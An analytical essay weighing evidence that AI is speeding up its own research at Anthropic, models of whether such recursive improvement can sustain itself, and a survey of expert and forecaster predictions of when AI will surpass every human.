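The first step separates software from computing. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. Suppose training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling the pace fits two years' growth into one, which makes the total 24 × 24, or 576-fold. If training runs still grow only fourfold, algorithms must supply the remaining 144-fold. On a logarithmic scale, they would be improving 2.8 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3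 for this step, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Next, she accounts for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally and computing for experiments has not grown any faster, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour.

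Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic has been moving at the new pace for months, so each further improvement takes more work than it did at the start. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about tenfold, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is usually a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. By that standard, Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people.

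Her reasoning magnifies any error in the starting figure. With the same growth rates, the first two steps turn METR's central estimate of 2 into a 7.7-fold speed-up of researchers, its low estimate of 1.3 into a speed-up of about 2.3-fold, and its high estimate of 3 into one of about 21-fold. The staff's answer of 12 agrees with Cotra's, but METR treats that poll as very loose evidence.

There are also reasons to doubt a figure as high as ten. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). If AI did that 26 percent unaided and the rest took as long as before, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten, they would also have to do the remaining 74 percent more than seven times as fast, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results. In April, Greenblatt considered a report that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's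 staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this as a gain as useful as having employees do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings, and calls it very unlikely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's finding is thus evidence that some informed sceptics had set their estimates too low, though it doesn't establish that the true figure is ten.

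### More chips for research

The second step of Cotra's argument assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it almost certainly grew faster. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip becomes more useful, so their company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive, and the company also increases their computing K-fold. With Greenblatt's weights, progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, AI directly contributes 55 percent of the gain and computing 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, divides METR's 80 percent into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research computing, with the other 20 percent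 still unexplained.

METR's findings are compatible with this. It ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, which is separate from the computing used for experiments. One employee told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said they are limited only by ideas and computing, no longer by code. METR foresaw no significant shortage of computing for experiments over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips.

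The calculation depends on the price of extra computing, since using more chips for research may leave fewer for training or for customers. If the cost of another chip rises steeply, the company will add fewer, and AI's share of the gain will be larger. By Tadepalli's figures, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research computing. AI's share would also be larger if labour mattered much more than computing, for example with weights of 90 and 10 percent. Tadepalli thinks such weights are unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research computing.

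If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's tenfold figure is too high. Making algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast would need only 2.8 times as much labour and 2.8 times as much computing, instead of 7.7 times as much labour alone. The allowance for harder ideas would raise this somewhat.

In Tadepalli's account, the company buys the extra chips only because AI has made them more useful, so both parts of the gain would disappear without AI, and how to divide the credit between them is partly a matter of convention. The division still matters when chips run short. If nearly half of the effect depends on adding computing, much of the loop will weaken once spending stops growing, and lawmakers could weaken it deliberately by limiting research computing.

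### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

An explosion in AI progress requires each improvement to add enough research effort to bring the next one sooner, so that growth keeps speeding up by itself. A one-time doubling of the pace does not meet this condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a figure that researchers can check. METR wants to know whether to expect faster growth because the risk from future systems depends on how capable they will be, according to a July note by two of the paper's nine authors (METR, 2026).

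The paper estimates, very roughly, that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than 15 percent. For example, Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than 15 percent more productive. Based on the past two years, the paper concludes that the gain per point is currently smaller than that.

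This condition is hard to meet. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so at 15 percent a point AI would have had to multiply research effort sevenfold in one year and fiftyfold in two. Even Cotra's figure falls short on average. If the whole tenfold speed-up had come during the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, labour would have risen by about 10 percent a point, and research effort by only about 5 percent if computing for experiments matters as much as labour. The latest points may have added more than the average, however, because AI becomes much more useful once it can do whole experiments and not only fragments of code. The paper also takes the degree of automation as given, and suggests that future modelling should include companies' choices about which tasks to automate.

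Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks the same question with computing held fixed. A higher index score brings more AI labour, which brings more research effort, which raises the score again. This loop accelerates only if the combined effect of these links is strong enough, and METR's assessment made him moderately more confident that it is. The assessment is direct evidence about the first link, the help that researchers get from better AI. It is weaker evidence about whether the loop would still accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock was growing.

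### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it is an extraordinary claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people, and that its supporters have offered little evidence for it. Research normally has diminishing returns, as the 18-fold increase in effort behind chip progress shows. Enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

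The feedback model already includes diminishing returns, through β. The chip figures that Thorstad relies on imply a β of only about 0.2, low enough for explosive growth if chips could have done chip research. Returns in the wider economy diminish much faster, and nobody knows which case AI research will resemble in the long run. So his first argument shows that Good was wrong to think an explosion inevitable, but it doesn't show that one is unlikely.

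His point about steady gains depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, each further 400 rating points gives a player the same roughly ten-to-one advantage over their former self. Steady gains were enough to take chess programs past the world champion, and they could take AI past the best human researchers without any acceleration.

Thorstad's objection about evidence is harder to answer. In 2024 hardly anyone had measured the loop in operation, and METR has now measured something like it at one company over one year. But the first column of the table shows a rate that keeps rising, which is different from a steady rate that doubles once and then stays steady. Distinguishing the two will take several more generations of models.

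Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how a speed-up could be real but temporary. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. A short robot quickly picks all the fruit within its reach, and people still have to pick the rest. A company that gives its agents a backlog of easy improvements will therefore see a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown until a better model can make harder ones. If each new model arrives just as the last one runs out of improvements it can make, the bursts could look like lasting acceleration. The acceleration could in fact last if each burst shortened the wait for the next model.

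### Experiments that take time

Even if AI speeds up research, each new model still takes time to train. Suppose a new generation of models takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, about a third as long. Even if the research took no time at all, the cycle would still last three months. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by using more efficient algorithms to finish training sooner. They can also test ideas on small models, though the benefits of some techniques appear only at full size.

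Choosing experiments better would also help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If one idea in ten works, researchers need ten experiments on average for each success. A filter that discarded half of the bad ideas and kept all the good ones would cut this to 5.5, so the same chips could find almost twice as many ideas that work. Chan and colleagues still expect limited computing and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations to reduce the acceleration. They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the computing goes to research, which would make a dispute like Tadepalli's much easier to settle.

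Some feedback has to come from outside the company. A program can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether an agent has managed a client's project well may take months, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The loop is therefore likely to run fastest in mathematics and software, where METR's evidence is also strongest. AI research also needs some slower feedback, because a researcher often finds out only after a year or more whether a line of work was worth starting. AI could become better than the best programmers well before it had enough of this experience to choose research directions as well as the best scientists.

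## Forecasts that AI will exceed every human within ten years

A few well-informed forecasters think that in 2027 AI could become more capable than every person, while the median member of a large expert panel puts a similar milestone in 2050.

### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed early forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might take over AI research and then surpass people at everything. It comes from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

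In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will reach two milestones. They expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning one good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

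In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, but even he put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. The forecasts changed mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a probability of under 4 percent for a speed-up that large by November.

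They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with various degrees of independence gives late 2027. Using staff estimates of how much faster AI makes their work gives mid-2028. None of these methods allows for AI speeding up its own improvement any further, which would bring the dates forward. However, staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

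The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), illustrates such an extrapolation for an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.5 times as fast in August, the gain would need one more doubling, and the date would be only five months later. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027.

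The group's main model also accounts for better AI speeding up research. Lifland and colleagues ran many simulations with different assumptions and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. That date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

This filtering favours assumptions that produced a large speed-up early, which also tend to produce early milestones. If part of Anthropic's speed-up came from something else, such as more chips for experiments, the filter has kept the wrong simulations. METR's range was wide, so the group has moved its dates a long way based on one uncertain measurement.

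Lifland and colleagues have no firm explanation of why their model was wrong. They examined different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but call the analysis highly preliminary. An earlier version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), may help explain the error. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of that delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, and METR's finding suggests that this assumption was too pessimistic.

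### Christiano, Patel and the companies

Paul Christiano, who doubted that AI would repeat the sudden human leap, now thinks very fast progress is possible. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gives his forecasts as a private citizen. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), he changed his view partly because AI produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because of METR's finding.

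The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, has changed his mind too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he was sceptical about the short term. Companies were paying for special training to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He thought this would be pointless if they were close to building something that learned as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published by November 2026, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

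Patel starts from mathematics, where AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little whether anyone understands why. An AI that keeps trying combinations of known ideas would suit them very well. He expects automated research to make so much progress in one year that AI would soon match experts in other fields.

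A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel (2026) that he saw no sign of what Patel forecasts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel agrees that today's models cannot automate all white-collar work, and that they are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. His forecast therefore depends on automated research removing that weakness.

Company leaders have been predicting similar dates for longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic went further and made an official forecast, telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). Redwood Research put the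 chance of this at about 6 percent. Only a few months remain before that date, and in November the best public models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI applies to its own employees.

Other statements are too vague to score. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says superintelligence is "in sight" (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell in a year whether he was right.

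### Surveys and public forecasts

In surveys, experts have mostly given later dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a median estimate of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, rising to 90 percent by 2075. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person.

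The research group AI Impacts conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 of them in 2023 and publishing the results in January 2024. Some participants were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others were asked the same question about every occupation, and gave a 50 percent chance only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses the gap of about 69 years to show how strongly wording affects the answers. It adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so their knowledge of AI may not make them good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

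The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has regularly surveyed a panel of experts since 2025. Its eighth survey, from April and May 2026, defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10-percent specialist on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

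The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. Asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median answers between 3 and 3.5 hours. In its November update, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long with 50 percent reliability. For earlier models, the task length at 80 percent reliability was usually a tenth to a fifth of the length at 50 percent, which would put Astra's at four to eight hours. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80 percent reliability around 2030.

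*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2062. By 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s. To qualify, a system must, among other things, be able to use a robot body to assemble a complicated model car. A machine could be better than every person at intellectual work and still fail that test, so the forecast may be later than the date that matters for the ten-year claim.

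### Doubts about capability

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. A person can accept the direction of each claim but doubt its speed. Doubts about the third claim don't count against the forecast that AI will exceed every human within ten years.

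In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimates about a 20 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether automated research can keep improving AI software very rapidly with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the real world. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that it can. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does. METR's assessment does not settle this, so neither view seems clearly unreasonable.

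Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence later often grant that AI will soon do such research, but think that progress in other fields requires data from those fields. Faster research at Anthropic therefore gives them no reason to change their minds. The weakest part of both Patel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's is the assumption that automating AI research will bring rapid progress in other fields, because excellent AI researchers would still need to find out how clients, patients and juries respond.

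Tadepalli also doubts that AI is helping researchers as much as Anthropic's staff believe. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the speed-up over having no AI must be larger.

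Others think companies need a different method. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn a model of the physical world, largely from video and other sensory data, and use it to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to pursue this approach. Still, in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

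Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable in situations that differ from their training. JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* quotes him as saying he highly doubts that AGI will arrive in three years but can't promise that it won't in ten. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that useful agents were about a decade away. When asked what would take so long, he answered, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, 2025). Agents have improved a great deal since then, but they fail at freelance projects largely in the ways he had in mind.

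*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) raises a more statistical objection. It proposes that METR's trend looked exponential because developers had added reasoning to their base models, and that growth would slow and begin to level off once the gain from reasoning ran out. METR's later measurements show no sign of a slowdown yet.

### Doubts about effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and its performance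 on open-ended ones. Only this last point is a doubt about capability, so the rest of their argument could be right even if a machine surpassed every person next year.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz also doubts the effects, drawing on his experience of making a hardware product. Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, a chip takes three months to make, and a ship from China takes three weeks, which more intelligence does not shorten. He expects machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, to succeed humanity in the long run, so he is not claiming that human capability is a limit. The delays he describes would affect capability only if the next improvement needed many more chips, since existing chips can run better software as soon as someone writes it.

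### Different thresholds

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss "timelines" may mean the date when AI reaches a certain capability, when that capability has physical effects, or when AI takes over. Even forecasts of capability differ in their thresholds.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
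| Christiano | Much better than humans at almost everything | About 33% by November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | More competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | More competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beats a top-10% specialist on 90% of non-physical tasks | Median 2050 |
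| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |

Part of the disagreement comes from forecasters using different thresholds. Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 are 13 years apart, but on the same question their probabilities differ by a little over 30 percentage points. Both told Patel that this gap was not huge.

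The expert panel's date is harder to explain this way. The panel's threshold is lower than the AI Futures Project's, since AI may fail on a tenth of the tasks and need not beat the best specialists, yet the panel's median date is more than twenty years later. The threshold also limits cost, which makes it somewhat harder to meet, but computing has been getting cheaper so quickly that this should add only a few years. Some of the gap may exist because the survey closed on 11 May, before the autumn's proofs and METR's assessment. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

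The ten-year claim requires less than most of these thresholds, since AI need not beat every specialist. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses a similarly modest standard in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He estimates a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. His median falls within the ten years, but he sees a large chance that it will take longer. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports a wider range from Ord, who is 80 percent confident that AGI will take between 3 and 100 years.

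The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that development continues without a major slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50 percent chance by 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 35 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

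### The record of past forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 the leading programs still relied on rules written by people and worked only in narrow fields. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected the same approach to extend to everything else. Forecasters who reason from AI's success in mathematics to all expert work could be making a similar mistake, although today's models can do far more kinds of work than Simon's programs could.

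More recent predictions have also failed. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted only one as a success, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

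Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks at the past 18 months and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months usually took between six and 18. The two records are compatible because only the loudest predictions were chosen for the ledger, where a late success is counted as a failure, while Todd considers how far off people were.

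Some forecasts have greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if progress continued at its current rate. By METR's measure, AI could complete such tasks about half the time by November 2026.

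The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median dates for AGI, by which they mean top-expert-dominating AI. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
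| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was only the most likely year, but several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. If a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 55 percent to all later years together, 2027 can be the most likely year even though the median is after 2029. In August 2026 the group judged that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. In November it calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Medians that move by several years within a year are better evidence that the range of possible dates is wide than that any particular date is right.

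Kokotajlo's older forecasts are among the best on record. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the future. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate", but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that this is true mainly of the technical ones. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and agents, but most of his forecasts about politics and culture failed. Extending trends worked well for predicting technical progress and poorly for predicting how people would respond to it. Whether governments or companies will slow AI down depends on how people respond, so even a forecaster with an excellent technical record may be wrong about when AI will exceed every human.
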